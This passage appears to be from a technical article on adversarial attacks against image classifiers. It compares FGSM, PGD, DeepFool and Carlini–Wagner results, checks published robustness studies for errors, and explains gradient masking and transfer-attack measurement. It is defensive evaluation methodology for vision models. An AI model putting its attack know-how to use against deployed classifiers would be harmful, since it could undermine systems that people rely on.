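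FGSM is weaker than the two iterated attacks mainly when it has to produce a particular label. With a randomly chosen wrong label as the target, it succeeded on 42% of the MNIST images and 51% of the CIFAR-10 images at any ε, while the iterated attacks succeeded on all of them. FGSM's average distances in that test (0.26 and 0.029) cover only its successes, so they overstate its strength.

#### The conflicting results for DeepFool

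Carlini and Wagner reported that DeepFool needs five times the perturbation of their own attack on CIFAR-10. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Brendel, Rauber and Bethge used the same two networks but found DeepFool slightly better than Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10.

Brendel and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly drawn images. For each image, they squared the ℓ2 distance and divided it by the number of input values (784 for MNIST, 3,072 for CIFAR-10). They reported the median of these scores. Multiplying that median by the number of input values and taking the square root gives the median ℓ2 distance, which for Carlini–Wagner on MNIST is √(784 × 0.0022) = 1.31.

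| | MNIST score | MNIST ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 score | CIFAR-10 ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.042 | 5.7 | 0.000025 | 0.28 |
| DeepFool | 0.0043 | 1.84 | 0.0000058 | 0.13 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0022 | 1.31 | 0.0000075 | 0.15 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.0036 | 1.68 | 0.0000056 | 0.13 |

The Boundary Attack, which the paper introduced, uses no gradients. It starts from a noisy image that the network already misclassifies and moves towards the original in small random steps, checking only whether the label is still wrong. Even so, it found smaller perturbations than Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10, so Carlini–Wagner must have failed to find the smallest perturbation on many images.

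One possible reason is that the attacks used different amounts of computation. Brendel and colleagues ran Carlini–Wagner with the default settings of its published code. On a network for larger photographs, that took 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes per image, far fewer than the 200,000 iterations in the original Carlini–Wagner paper. The Boundary Attack took 1.2 million forward passes.

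Three of the four distances that both papers report agree well. The exception is DeepFool on CIFAR-10, for which one paper reports an average of 0.85 and the other a median of 0.13. A few images with very large perturbations could raise the average this much. The implementations may also differ, because Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, while Brendel and colleagues used the one in Foolbox, a public library of attacks.

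Addepalli and colleagues' results help to settle the question, because they too reported averages, and for all three sets.

| Average ℓ2 distance | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, undefended | 1.60 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Carlini–Wagner, undefended | 1.43 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| DeepFool, adversarially trained | 5.32 | 3.43 | 1.10 |
| Carlini–Wagner, adversarially trained | 3.05 | 2.14 | 0.70 |

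DeepFool's average perturbation on their undefended CIFAR-10 network was 0.18, so the earlier figure of 0.85 probably makes the attack look much weaker than it is. On undefended MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, the size of DeepFool's perturbations came within about 15% of Carlini–Wagner's, with a small fraction of the computation. On adversarially trained networks, DeepFool's perturbations were 58% to 74% larger than Carlini–Wagner's. DeepFool is a good quick measure for undefended models but overstates the robustness of defended ones.

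DeepFool also left about 5% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly classified on the undefended network, even though it had no limit on perturbation size. A likely reason is that it ran on all test images and accidentally corrected some of the 7.7% that the network already misclassified.

#### Why raw distances don't compare datasets

All of these distances are larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, but how much larger depends on the measure. The Carlini–Wagner results alone give very different answers:

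| How much larger the MNIST distance is | Ratio |
|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance | 8 |
| ℓ∞ distance | 14 |
| ℓ2 distance divided by the square root of the number of input values | 16 |
| ℓ∞ distance as a share of the distance between classes | 4 |
| Brendel and colleagues' score | 293 |

The last ratio is so high because the score is a *squared* distance. The square root of the ratio is 17, close to the value in the third row. The fourth row uses Yang and colleagues' smallest distances between classes. MNIST is harder to attack by every measure, but the same experiment supports "four times harder" and "sixteen times harder" equally well.

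The networks differ as well as the images. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network had 98% accuracy on its training images but only 80% on the test images, a sign that it had largely memorised the training set. Another network trained on the same photographs could have different distances. The errors of Carlini and Wagner's network may also lower the average. If an image is already misclassified, the easiest wrong label to reach is the one the network already gives, so the required change is close to zero. If so, leaving out the 20% of images that were misclassified would raise the average from 0.17 to about 0.21. Carlini and Wagner did leave such images out for ImageNet.

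Results for different models are "not directly comparable", according to the paper. The distances within a single column, however, were meant for comparing attacks on the same network and images.

### Later attacks and the best current models

Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model has held up well against newer attacks. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on published models, gave it 44.04% robust accuracy in its edition of late 2020. That is less than two points below the 45.8% in the original paper. (The accuracy without an attack also differs a little, at 87.14% instead of 87.3%, so the two versions of the model may not be identical.)

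Few other robustness results from that period were as reliable. *RobustBench* (2021) reports that a large study using AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than originally published for almost all models. In the 2020 edition, four defended models had less than 2% robust accuracy. An undefended wide ResNet had 0.00%, so Mądry's undefended wide network probably kept 3.5% under PGD because the attack was too weak to lower it further.

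Defences for CIFAR-10 have improved a great deal since then. The best model in the 2020 edition scored 65.87%. A later copy of the table, in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, lists two 2023 models at the top, with 71.07% and 70.69%. Both used 50 million artificial images in training. Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 model scored 73.71%, though newer entries may have overtaken it. These figures are all for AutoAttack at 8/255, so they compare directly with the 44.04% for Mądry's model.

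The best robust accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST is less certain, because the 2020 edition of RobustBench ranks only CIFAR-10 models. The highest figures from the experiments above are 94.1% for MNIST and 79.0% for Fashion-MNIST, both from Addepalli and colleagues' adversarially trained networks under 1,000-step PGD. The MNIST figure is probably several points too high. Restarts lowered the same network's accuracy by more than two points on a sample of images, and Addepalli and colleagues did not run Square Attack, which is particularly strong on MNIST. The Fashion-MNIST figure is probably more accurate, because it hardly changed with more steps or restarts. Newer models may do better on either dataset.

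The table below gives the main results for each attack. The small CNN (the convolutional network for MNIST) and the narrow and wide ResNets are Mądry's, the LeNet variants and the ResNet-18s are Addepalli's, and the undefended wide ResNet in the AutoAttack row is RobustBench's. Percentages are robust accuracies, and the other numbers are average ℓ2 distances, which have no budget. "Trained" means adversarially trained with PGD.

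| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, undefended | small CNN, 0.3: 6.4% | LeNet variant, 0.1: 16.6% | narrow ResNet, 8/255: 27.5% |
| FGSM, trained | small CNN, 0.3: 95.6% | LeNet variant, 0.1: 81.4% | wide ResNet, 8/255: 56.1% |
| Basic iterative method, undefended | LeNet variant, 0.3: 0.5% | LeNet variant, 0.1: 2.4% | ResNet-18, 8/255: 0.0% |
| Basic iterative method, trained | LeNet variant, 0.3: 94.9% | LeNet variant, 0.1: 80.2% | ResNet-18, 8/255: 51.2% |
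| PGD, undefended | LeNet variant, 0.3: 0.0% | LeNet variant, 0.1: 0.3% | narrow ResNet, 8/255: 0.8% |
| PGD, trained | small CNN, 0.3: 89.3% | LeNet variant, 0.1: 79.0% | wide ResNet, 8/255: 45.8% |
| DeepFool, undefended | LeNet variant, no budget: 1.60 | LeNet variant, no budget: 0.47 | ResNet-18, no budget: 0.18 |
| DeepFool, trained | LeNet variant, no budget: 5.32 | LeNet variant, no budget: 3.43 | ResNet-18, no budget: 1.10 |
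| Carlini–Wagner, undefended | LeNet variant, no budget: 1.43 | LeNet variant, no budget: 0.41 | ResNet-18, no budget: 0.11 |
| Carlini–Wagner, trained | LeNet variant, no budget: 3.05 | LeNet variant, no budget: 2.14 | ResNet-18, no budget: 0.70 |
| AutoAttack, undefended | not in RobustBench (2020) | not in RobustBench (2020) | wide ResNet, 8/255: 0.00% |
| AutoAttack, trained | not in RobustBench (2020) | not in RobustBench (2020) | Mądry's wide ResNet, 8/255: 44.04% |

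## How to tell that a comparison of attacks has gone wrong

Readers can find many errors in a comparison of attacks from its published numbers alone. Two signs of error are a thorough attack that does less damage than a crude one, and altered images that differ from the originals by more than the stated budget allows. Two published comparisons that cover MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain examples of both.

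### An iterated attack that does worse than a single step

Zarras and colleagues (*PeerJ Computer Science*, 2025) ran FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner on all three datasets against five networks: a fully connected one, LeNet, a simple CNN, MobileNetV2 and VGG11. On MNIST, FGSM lowered the fully connected network's accuracy by 68 percentage points, while PGD lowered it by only 33.

If both attacks had the same ε, PGD was poorly configured. Every image that FGSM produced was also within PGD's budget, so PGD missed errors that a single step had found on at least 35% of the test images. A common cause is that the steps are too few or too small for the attack to use its full budget. If PGD instead had a smaller ε than FGSM, the two losses in accuracy come from different amounts of change and cannot be compared. In either case, the result does not show that FGSM is the stronger attack.

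Readers need the attack settings to decide between these explanations. According to PeerJ's *Review History*, a reviewer of the second version noted that it lacked the attacks' hyperparameters, and the journal accepted the third version after another reviewer found all remarks addressed. Zarras and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune the settings for each model. Uniform settings are reasonable for running many models through one tool, but they can suit one network and be too weak for another.

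Repeating the experiment does not solve this problem, because a badly configured attack fails in much the same way every time. Zarras and colleagues ran theirs five times, which one reviewer counted in the paper's favour, but repetition shows only how much the results vary by chance. A better safeguard is to count an image as broken if *any* of the attacks breaks it. The fully connected network would then lose at least 68 points.

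The same reviewer lists the study's measures as accuracy, F1 score, precision, recall, mean confidence and misclassification rate. The list omits the size of the change to the image, which is a serious gap for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner because that size is their main result.

### A model that was already failing

Zarras and colleagues' MobileNetV2 had just 18% accuracy on CIFAR-10 before any attack, and guessing gives 10%. FGSM lowered its accuracy by only 3 percentage points, but this isn't evidence of robustness because the model had little accuracy to lose.

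Converting the loss into an attack success rate narrows the gap to the simple CNN, but MobileNetV2 still looks far more robust:

| Network and dataset | Accuracy before attack | Points lost | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN, MNIST | 96% | 84 | 88% |
| Simple CNN, CIFAR-10 | 61% | 43 | 70% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 18% | 3 | 17% |

The extreme case is a network that predicts "frog" for every image. It is right about a tenth of the time, and no attack can change its prediction, so its attack success rate is zero. A network that has barely learned anything may behave similarly, because its logits hardly depend on the image. No formula corrects for this. The only remedy is to leave the network out or train it properly, and even Isong's tiny network reached 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

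One reviewer noted that simpler networks such as LeNet sometimes resisted attacks better than VGG11 and MobileNetV2. This ranking is evidence about the designs only if all the networks were trained about equally well.

Converting accuracy losses to success rates does help for the simple CNN. Its accuracy falls by 84 points on MNIST and 43 on CIFAR-10, about a twofold difference, but it started at only 61% on CIFAR-10. The success rates are closer, at 88% and 70%.

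The remaining difference is still the opposite of what we would expect, because undefended MNIST networks normally need larger perturbations than CIFAR-10 networks. A larger perturbation budget on MNIST or a weak attack on CIFAR-10 could explain it. For comparison, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM overturned 70% of the correct answers of Mądry and colleagues' undefended narrow ResNet, and PGD overturned 99%.

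### Changes that are too large for the budget

Podder and Ghosh (2024), in *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested six attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a public library, on small networks trained for five passes over the training images. They ran FGSM at ε = 0.1 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but gave full results for the other attacks only on MNIST. They also published several measures of how much each attack changed the images, which makes their results unusually easy to check.

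The most useful of these measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(L ÷ RMSE)

L is the largest possible pixel value. RMSE is the root-mean-square change, the square root of the average squared change per pixel. With pixel values from 0 to 1, L is 1 and the formula turns round to

RMSE = 10^(−PSNR ÷ 20)

A high PSNR therefore means a small change. Multiplying the RMSE by 28, the square root of 784, gives the ℓ2 size of the change on MNIST. The last two columns below are calculated this way, assuming the 0-to-1 scale because Podder and Ghosh do not state their value of L.

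| Attack on MNIST | Accuracy | Loss | PSNR | RMSE | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10% | 3.08 | 22.5 | 0.075 | 2.1 |
| Basic iterative method | 2% | 16.5 | 22.6 | 0.075 | 2.1 |
| JSMA (changes as few pixels as possible) | 7.5% | 0.98 | 23.6 | 0.066 | 1.9 |
| PGD | 1.4% | 80.9 | 13.5 | 0.21 | 5.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.7% | 0.07 | 13.4 | 0.21 | 6.0 |
| DeepFool | 1.0% | 2,783 | 2.6 | 0.74 | 20.7 |

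#### Carlini–Wagner

Carlini–Wagner left the network with 97.7% accuracy, about what a small network scores on MNIST without any attack. An attack with no limit on the size of its changes should bring an undefended network close to zero accuracy, so this one clearly failed. It may have failed because its constant c was too low.

The Carlini–Wagner images have an ℓ2 change of 6.0, more than four times the average that Carlini and Wagner needed on MNIST, yet the network's accuracy on them was still 97.7%. All four image measures are also nearly the same as those for PGD, which left only 1.4% accuracy. The program may have measured PGD's images both times.

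#### DeepFool

Accuracy in the table is lowest under DeepFool, which Podder and Ghosh name the most effective attack, but its RMSE of 0.74 is very large. Turning every pixel of a digit middle grey would give an RMSE of at most 0.5. An RMSE of 0.74 on an MNIST image corresponds to an ℓ2 change of about 21, roughly ten times DeepFool's average of around 2 on undefended MNIST networks in the experiments described earlier.

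The loss leads to the same conclusion and does not depend on the pixel scale. DeepFool stops just past a class boundary, where the correct class and one wrong class have almost equal probabilities. If each has a probability near 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. Even with all ten classes tied, it would only be 2.3. A loss of 2,783 means that the images were nowhere near the boundary. (JSMA also stops soon after the label changes, and its loss of 0.98 is what one would expect.)

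Podder and Ghosh mention that DeepFool altered the images substantially. The low accuracy therefore results from very large changes and does not measure how well DeepFool finds small ones.

#### PGD, FGSM and the basic iterative method

An attack that changes no pixel by more than ε cannot have an RMSE above ε. PGD's RMSE was 0.21, so it cannot have used the same budget of 0.1 as FGSM. A budget of 0.3 would fit better, since the clipping calculation for MNIST gives an RMSE of about 0.23 at that budget. If PGD did use 0.3, it had three times FGSM's budget, and part of its advantage comes from that.

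The basic iterative method made changes of the same size as FGSM's but reduced accuracy to 2%, compared with 10% for FGSM. This comparison does support Podder and Ghosh's conclusion that iterated attacks are more effective than single-step ones.

#### FGSM on the other datasets

At ε = 0.1, PSNR cannot fall below 20 decibels on a 0-to-1 scale. The FGSM results meet this condition on only one of the three datasets:

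| FGSM at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy | PSNR | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 22.3 | 0.077 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 19% | 4.3 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12% | 18.6 | 0.117 |

The MNIST RMSE matches the value expected from clipping, 0.1 × √0.595 = 0.077. The Fashion-MNIST RMSE is six times the perturbation limit, and CIFAR-100 also exceeds the limit, with an RMSE of 0.36.

A different pixel scale could explain this, because using the wrong L would make the PSNR wrong even if the attack was correct. But Podder and Ghosh also measured the angle between the original and altered images, treating each as a vector of pixel values. Multiplying either image by a constant does not affect this angle, which was 1.08 radians (62 degrees) on Fashion-MNIST. If a garment with a brightness of 0.5 fills half the image, a change within ε = 0.1 can produce an angle of at most 16 degrees.

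So either ε was much larger relative to the pixel values than it appears, or the program compared mismatched images. The second explanation seems more likely, because the attack probably worked. The accuracy of 19% is close to the 16.6% that Addepalli and colleagues' undefended Fashion-MNIST network kept under FGSM at the same budget.

#### Comparing networks

Podder and Ghosh also varied the networks to see which ones resist FGSM best. They report that new settings raised accuracy under attack from 19% to 59.7% on Fashion-MNIST and from 12% to 18.7% on CIFAR-10. However, the new runs used ε = 0.01 instead of 0.1, and a perturbation limit ten times smaller could account for the whole improvement.

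Their MNIST tables contain simpler errors. Five networks with between 100 and 1,000 neurons have exactly the same losses and accuracies as five networks with between 2 and 200 output classes, which suggests a copying mistake. One accuracy is given as 1.24, presumably instead of 0.124.

That last row has the same settings as the first row in its table. The losses are 3.08 and 2.75, so two runs with identical settings can differ by 0.33. The networks with 100 and 150 neurons differ by only 0.06, well within that variation.

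Podder and Ghosh warn that the network design and the dataset may have influenced their results, and that their measures may not fully capture the effect of an attack. They recommend comparisons with baseline models and standard testing frameworks. Publishing each network's accuracy before the attack would also have helped. They measured it, but their tables give only the accuracy after it.

### Gradient masking

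An attack can be set up correctly and still fail because the model's gradients are misleading. The clearest example comes from Mądry and colleagues, who trained two CIFAR-10 ResNets only on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255.

| Accuracy of the FGSM-trained networks | Narrow ResNet | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 90.3% |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 95.1% |
| FGSM after a small random step | 90.4% | 95.0% |
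| FGSM images made on an undefended wide ResNet | 61.5% | 53.7% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Both networks were more accurate on FGSM images than on ordinary ones. An attack should lower accuracy, so the FGSM row alone shows that something is wrong.

Mądry and colleagues attribute the effect to how few examples FGSM produces. For each image and each state of the network, FGSM produces only one example, always at the edge of the budget. The network can learn to classify that example correctly without becoming robust to anything else. FGSM also uses the correct label to compute the change, so the pattern it adds can reveal the label.

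A made-up example shows how the gradient can mislead the attack. Suppose the loss along the direction of the FGSM step is as follows:

| Change, in brightness levels | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The gradient at the original image correctly indicates that the loss rises in this direction. FGSM jumps the full eight levels, past the peak, to a point where the loss is 0.05 and the correct class has a probability of 95%. PGD moves two levels at a time and reaches the peak after two steps. The loss there is 3.0, so the correct class has a probability of only 5% and the model misclassifies the image. FGSM would also have succeeded with a budget of four levels, so an attack that gets weaker as ε grows is another warning sign.

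The row with images from an undefended network is the most useful for detecting masking. Those images were computed without access to the FGSM-trained networks, yet they caused far more errors than FGSM with full access. The wide network's error rate was 46% on those images and 5% on images computed from its own gradients. An attack that uses white-box access well can't be weaker than one without it, so a result like this means that the gradients are a poor guide for the attack.

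Masking can reverse the ranking of two defences. Under FGSM, the narrow network trained on FGSM examples scored 90.9% and the one trained with PGD scored 51.7%. Under 20-step PGD, they scored 0.0% and 43.7%.

Testing a defence only with FGSM can also produce impossible results. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier defence, tested only this way, with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. That is well above the budget at which an attack can turn every image the same grey.

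Training on FGSM examples can be useful at smaller budgets. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD.

### The same attack from different libraries

Even with sensible settings and accurate gradients, an attack's result depends on which implementation is used. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) list three recurring flaws in how researchers test attacks: they use different models and measures, allow different amounts of computation, and rely on library versions that nobody has checked against the original code.

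In *AttackBench*, the same group measured the effect of these flaws. They ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, in over 800 configurations, on five CIFAR-10 models, four of them with a defence, and four ImageNet models. The implementations came from six public libraries and the attacks' original developers, and ran with their default settings as far as possible. A wrapper around each model enforced the limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes.

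The wrapper also saved the best adversarial example found along the way. Many implementations return only the last one, which may be worse.

#### The optimality score

The benchmark scores each attack by its curve of robust accuracy against ε. For comparison, it builds an ideal curve by taking the smallest successful perturbation that any of the attacks found for each image. The score, called optimality, is

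optimality = (A₀ − A) ÷ (A₀ − A*)

A is the area under the attack's curve, and A* is the area under the ideal curve. A₀ is the area if the attack never succeeded. It equals the model's ordinary accuracy times the ε at which the ideal curve reaches zero.

Suppose a model has 90% accuracy and the ideal curve reaches zero at ε = 0.05. Then A₀ is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. If the area under the ideal curve is 0.015 and the area under the attack's curve is 0.024, the attack's optimality is (0.045 − 0.024) ÷ (0.045 − 0.015), or 70%. An attack that never lowers the model's accuracy scores 0%, and one that always finds the best known perturbation scores 100%. The true smallest perturbations may be smaller than the best known ones, so a score of 100% would not prove that an attack is perfect.

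#### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives average scores over the five CIFAR-10 models. APGD is AutoAttack's automatic version of PGD. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values.

| Attack | Norm | Implementation | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | ℓ∞ | original | 97.5% |
| APGD | ℓ∞ | ART | 77.5% |
| Basic iterative method | ℓ∞ | Foolbox | 94.6% |
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | five libraries | 62.9% |
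| DeepFool | ℓ∞ | Foolbox | 46.8% |
| APGD | ℓ1 | original | 90.9% |
| APGD | ℓ1 | ART | 26% |
| FGSM, ℓ2 version | ℓ2 | four libraries | 37.9% |
| DeepFool | ℓ2 | ART | 32.3% |
| Basic iterative method | ℓ2 | ART | 22.6% |

In ℓ2, ART's basic iterative method scored lower than a single-step attack, as PGD did in Zarras and colleagues' results. ART's DeepFool failed on about 15% of the images in ℓ2, even with no limit on the size of the change. Podder and Ghosh also used ART, so their odd DeepFool result may come more from the code than from the algorithm, although the benchmark did not include MNIST.

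DeepFool's low scores are consistent with its good results on undefended networks. It makes one short run and stops, while the benchmark gave FGSM ten tries to find the best ε. Four of the five models were also defended, and DeepFool overestimates the robustness of defended models.

A default setting often causes a low score. For APGD in ℓ1, ART starts from five random points and the original code from one. The extra starts used up the 2,000 passes before the search had reached small values of ε. The ART version might do much better with more passes, so the 26% score applies only to this code under this limit.

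The choice of loss had a similar effect on ImageNet. The original APGD code, with cross-entropy, scored 39.1% in ℓ∞, while another library's version, which uses the DLR loss by default, scored 97%. The developers' own code is therefore not always the safest choice.

The study also found programming errors that stop an attack. For example, one library's DeepFool crashes if an image has a label equal to the number of classes. Such errors are fairly harmless because the user notices them. An attack that finishes but returns poor results is more dangerous because it makes the model look robust.

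The 2025 version of *AttackBench* concludes that researchers should test new defences with attacks other than the usual ones. This is more important in ℓ1 and ℓ2 than in ℓ∞, because some of the best ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks are less widely used. The two best ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 were both forms of APGD, which AutoAttack already includes. No implementation reached 100% in any norm, so combining several attacks is still worthwhile.

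### A checklist

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published the best-known list of such checks, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, in 2019. The list below combines its advice with lessons from *AttackBench* and the two comparisons above. The first five checks need only the published numbers, and the others require running the attacks.

1. Find the norm, ε, pixel scale and goal (any wrong label, or a particular one) of every attack. Fixed-budget attacks that differ in any of these do not belong in the same ranking.
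2. Look up each model's accuracy before the attack. Leave out any ten-class model that is close to 10%, and be wary of a CIFAR-10 model below 80%.
3. Convert robust accuracies and point losses into attack success rates before comparing models or datasets.
4. Compare the size of the changes with the budget. On a 0-to-1 scale, PSNR should be at least 10.5 decibels at ε = 0.3, 20 at 0.1 and 30.1 at 8/255. For DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner on undefended networks, an average ℓ2 change far above 2 on MNIST or 0.2 on CIFAR-10 is suspicious.
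5. Check that PGD does at least as much damage as FGSM at the same ε. A deficit of more than a point or so means that PGD has bad settings or a bug.
6. Raise ε in stages. Accuracy should keep falling, to about 10% or less at ε = 0.5 and to zero without any limit. If some images survive an unlimited attack, the attack is not working properly.
7. Attack the model without its gradients, using random noise, images made on another model, and Square Attack. If any of these breaks many images that the white-box attack missed, suspect gradient masking.
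8. Give every attack the same number of forward and backward passes, and keep the best image from each run. Then double the number of passes until the results stop changing.
9. Run the same attack from a second library on a few hundred images, and try a second loss function. If the results differ by more than chance allows, find out why before running the full test.
10. For a defended model, design at least one attack around the way the defence works, since a standard attack may miss its weak point. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack, and publish the code and the trained model so that others can try to break it.

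## How to run a transfer attack and measure it fairly

A transfer attack involves two models, so its success rate depends on both of them and on what they have in common. The surrogate supplies the gradients, while the target only labels the finished images. A sound test has eight steps:

1. Record what the two models share: training images, architecture, training method and preprocessing.
2. Select the test images that both models classify correctly.
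3. Run the attack on the surrogate at a stated norm and ε, and note its success rate there.
4. Save the altered images as ordinary image files, and check the saved copies against the budget.
5. Give these images to the target and count the errors.
6. Give the target the same originals with random noise of the same size, and count again.
7. Attack the target with its own gradients, to see how much a white-box attack would achieve.
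8. Repeat with newly trained surrogates, and with the two models' roles swapped.

Suppose the surrogate classifies 9,300 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, the target classifies 9,200 correctly, and 8,900 of these images are the same. If the target misclassifies 4,450 of those 8,900 after the attack, the transfer rate is 50%. If random noise of the same size causes only 178 errors, or 2%, then nearly all the attack's effect comes from the direction of the change.

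Counting all 10,000 images could inflate the success rate by up to eight percentage points, because the target already misclassified 800 of them before the attack. Including images that the surrogate misclassifies can lower the rate, because some attacks stop as soon as the surrogate's label is wrong and return those images unchanged.

When a study has several targets, the fairest test set is the images that every model classifies correctly. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used 5,000 ImageNet images that all four of its undefended networks classified correctly.

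The largest recent comparison, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), seems to lack this safeguard for its defended models. It counts every wrong label from the target as a success. Its 27 gradient-based attacks score between 39.7% and 49.7% on an adversarially trained ImageNet network. Such networks make many mistakes on ordinary photographs, so most of the 39.7% were probably misclassified before the attack. If the network already misclassified 39% of the images, the weakest attack caused errors on about 1% of those it had classified correctly and the strongest on about 18%, a much larger relative difference than the reported scores show.

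### Noise of the same size

Zhao and colleagues point out that many directions, including random ones, can cause an untargeted error. The noise test measures how often random noise does so. A simple way to make the noise is to randomly flip the sign of each pixel's change in the finished perturbation, which preserves its ℓ∞ and ℓ2 size. On MNIST, clipping then shrinks the noise, so its ℓ2 size needs to be measured again. If the noise is now much smaller than the attack's change, the comparison overstates the attack's advantage.

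### What the attacker shares with the target

The term "black-box" covers attackers with very different amounts of knowledge about the target. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) divides that knowledge into four parts: the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. A white-box attacker has all four. The paper's black-box attacker knows only that the inputs are pixels, and has to collect similar data and train a surrogate without querying the target.

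Most tests assume more than that. The table includes two further experiments on CIFAR-10, one from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) and one from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

| Test | Training images | Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Demontis and colleagues, MNIST digits 8 and 9 | different images from the same source | same or different |
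| Nakkiran, CIFAR-10 | the same | the same, with new random starting weights |
| Zhao and colleagues, ImageNet | the same | different |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | the same | same or different, with different training methods |

A transfer rate from the second row measures something narrower than one from the first. On any of the small datasets, a researcher can easily test the weaker assumption by splitting the training images in half and training one model on each half.

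Preprocessing is easier to overlook. If both models normalise their inputs identically and the program passes normalised values directly between them, the test doesn't show whether the attack still works once the image is saved as an ordinary file. The target may also resize images differently. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Inception-v3 takes images 299 pixels wide, while the other three networks take 224.

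### How aligned gradients carry an attack across

Demontis and colleagues derived a simple formula for how much a transfer attack raises the target's loss. Let g be the target's input gradient and ĝ the surrogate's. For a small change δ, the target's loss rises by about δ · g, which multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient entry and adds up the results. The best single step against the surrogate in ℓ2 follows the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length ε:

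δ = ε ĝ ÷ ‖ĝ‖₂

Substituting this into δ · g gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε (ĝ · g) ÷ ‖ĝ‖₂ = ε ‖g‖₂ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. In a white-box attack the two gradients are identical, the cosine is 1, and the rise is ε‖g‖₂. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that the transfer attack keeps.

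Suppose an attack on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and the target's loss starts at 0.1 with a gradient of length 4.

| Cosine | Rise in loss | New loss | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (white-box) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.018 (typical random direction) | 0.04 | 0.14 | 87% |

At a cosine of 0.5, whether the target makes an error depends on how the other classes share the remaining 67%. At 0.1, the target still classifies the input correctly. To match the white-box rise, the attack would need twice the budget at a cosine of 0.5 and ten times at 0.1.

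Even a cosine of 0.1 is far above chance. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and 0.036 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and it is negative half the time.

For an ℓ∞ attack, transfer depends on whether the signs of the two gradients agree, rather than on the angle between them. The attack moves each pixel by ε in the direction of the surrogate's gradient sign, which helps if the target's gradient has the same sign and hurts if it has the opposite one. If the signs agree on pixels that make up a fraction a of the target's total absolute gradient, the attack keeps 2a − 1 of its white-box effect. It therefore needs 75% agreement to keep half the effect and 55% to keep a tenth.

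The formula also explains why attacks may transfer well from model A to model B but badly from B to A. Swapping the surrogate and the target leaves the cosine unchanged but replaces one model's gradient length with the other's. Because the formula is a first-order estimate, it is less reliable for large budgets and strongly curved losses. It also uses a single angle, which can't describe the path of an iterated attack.

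### What Demontis and colleagues measured

To test the theory, Demontis and colleagues trained models to tell MNIST 8s from 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on a separate 5,900, used 1,000 for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The models were support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests. They made high-complexity and low-complexity versions of each, mainly by changing the regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model's weights small).

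Gradient alignment predicted transfer well. Pairs of models with a higher cosine between their gradients produced more similar perturbations, and transfer attacks between them came closer to the white-box error rate. Measuring the cosine requires one gradient from each model per image and no attack. An attacker without the target's gradients can't measure it, but a researcher with both models can use it to help explain why one surrogate works better than another.

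Simpler targets had smaller input gradients and were harder to fool, but simpler surrogates on average produced examples that transferred better. Demontis and colleagues attribute the better transfer to the simpler surrogate's smoother loss, which has fewer local peaks that depend on its particular training images. An attack that climbs such a peak may not raise another model's loss. These comparisons hold only between models of the same kind. The high-complexity logistic classifier, for example, had the largest gradients of all but was not the easiest to fool.

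Adversarial examples made on surrogates trained with only a fifth of the data, or 1,180 images, transferred about as well as those made on surrogates trained with all of it. This favors the attacker, although classifying two digits with small models is a much easier problem than CIFAR-10.

The random forests show that a target without gradients can still be vulnerable. One tree decided between 8 and 9 by checking whether a certain pixel was above 0.002. The attack, computed on another model, raised this pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the answer.

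### Why separately trained models have similar gradients

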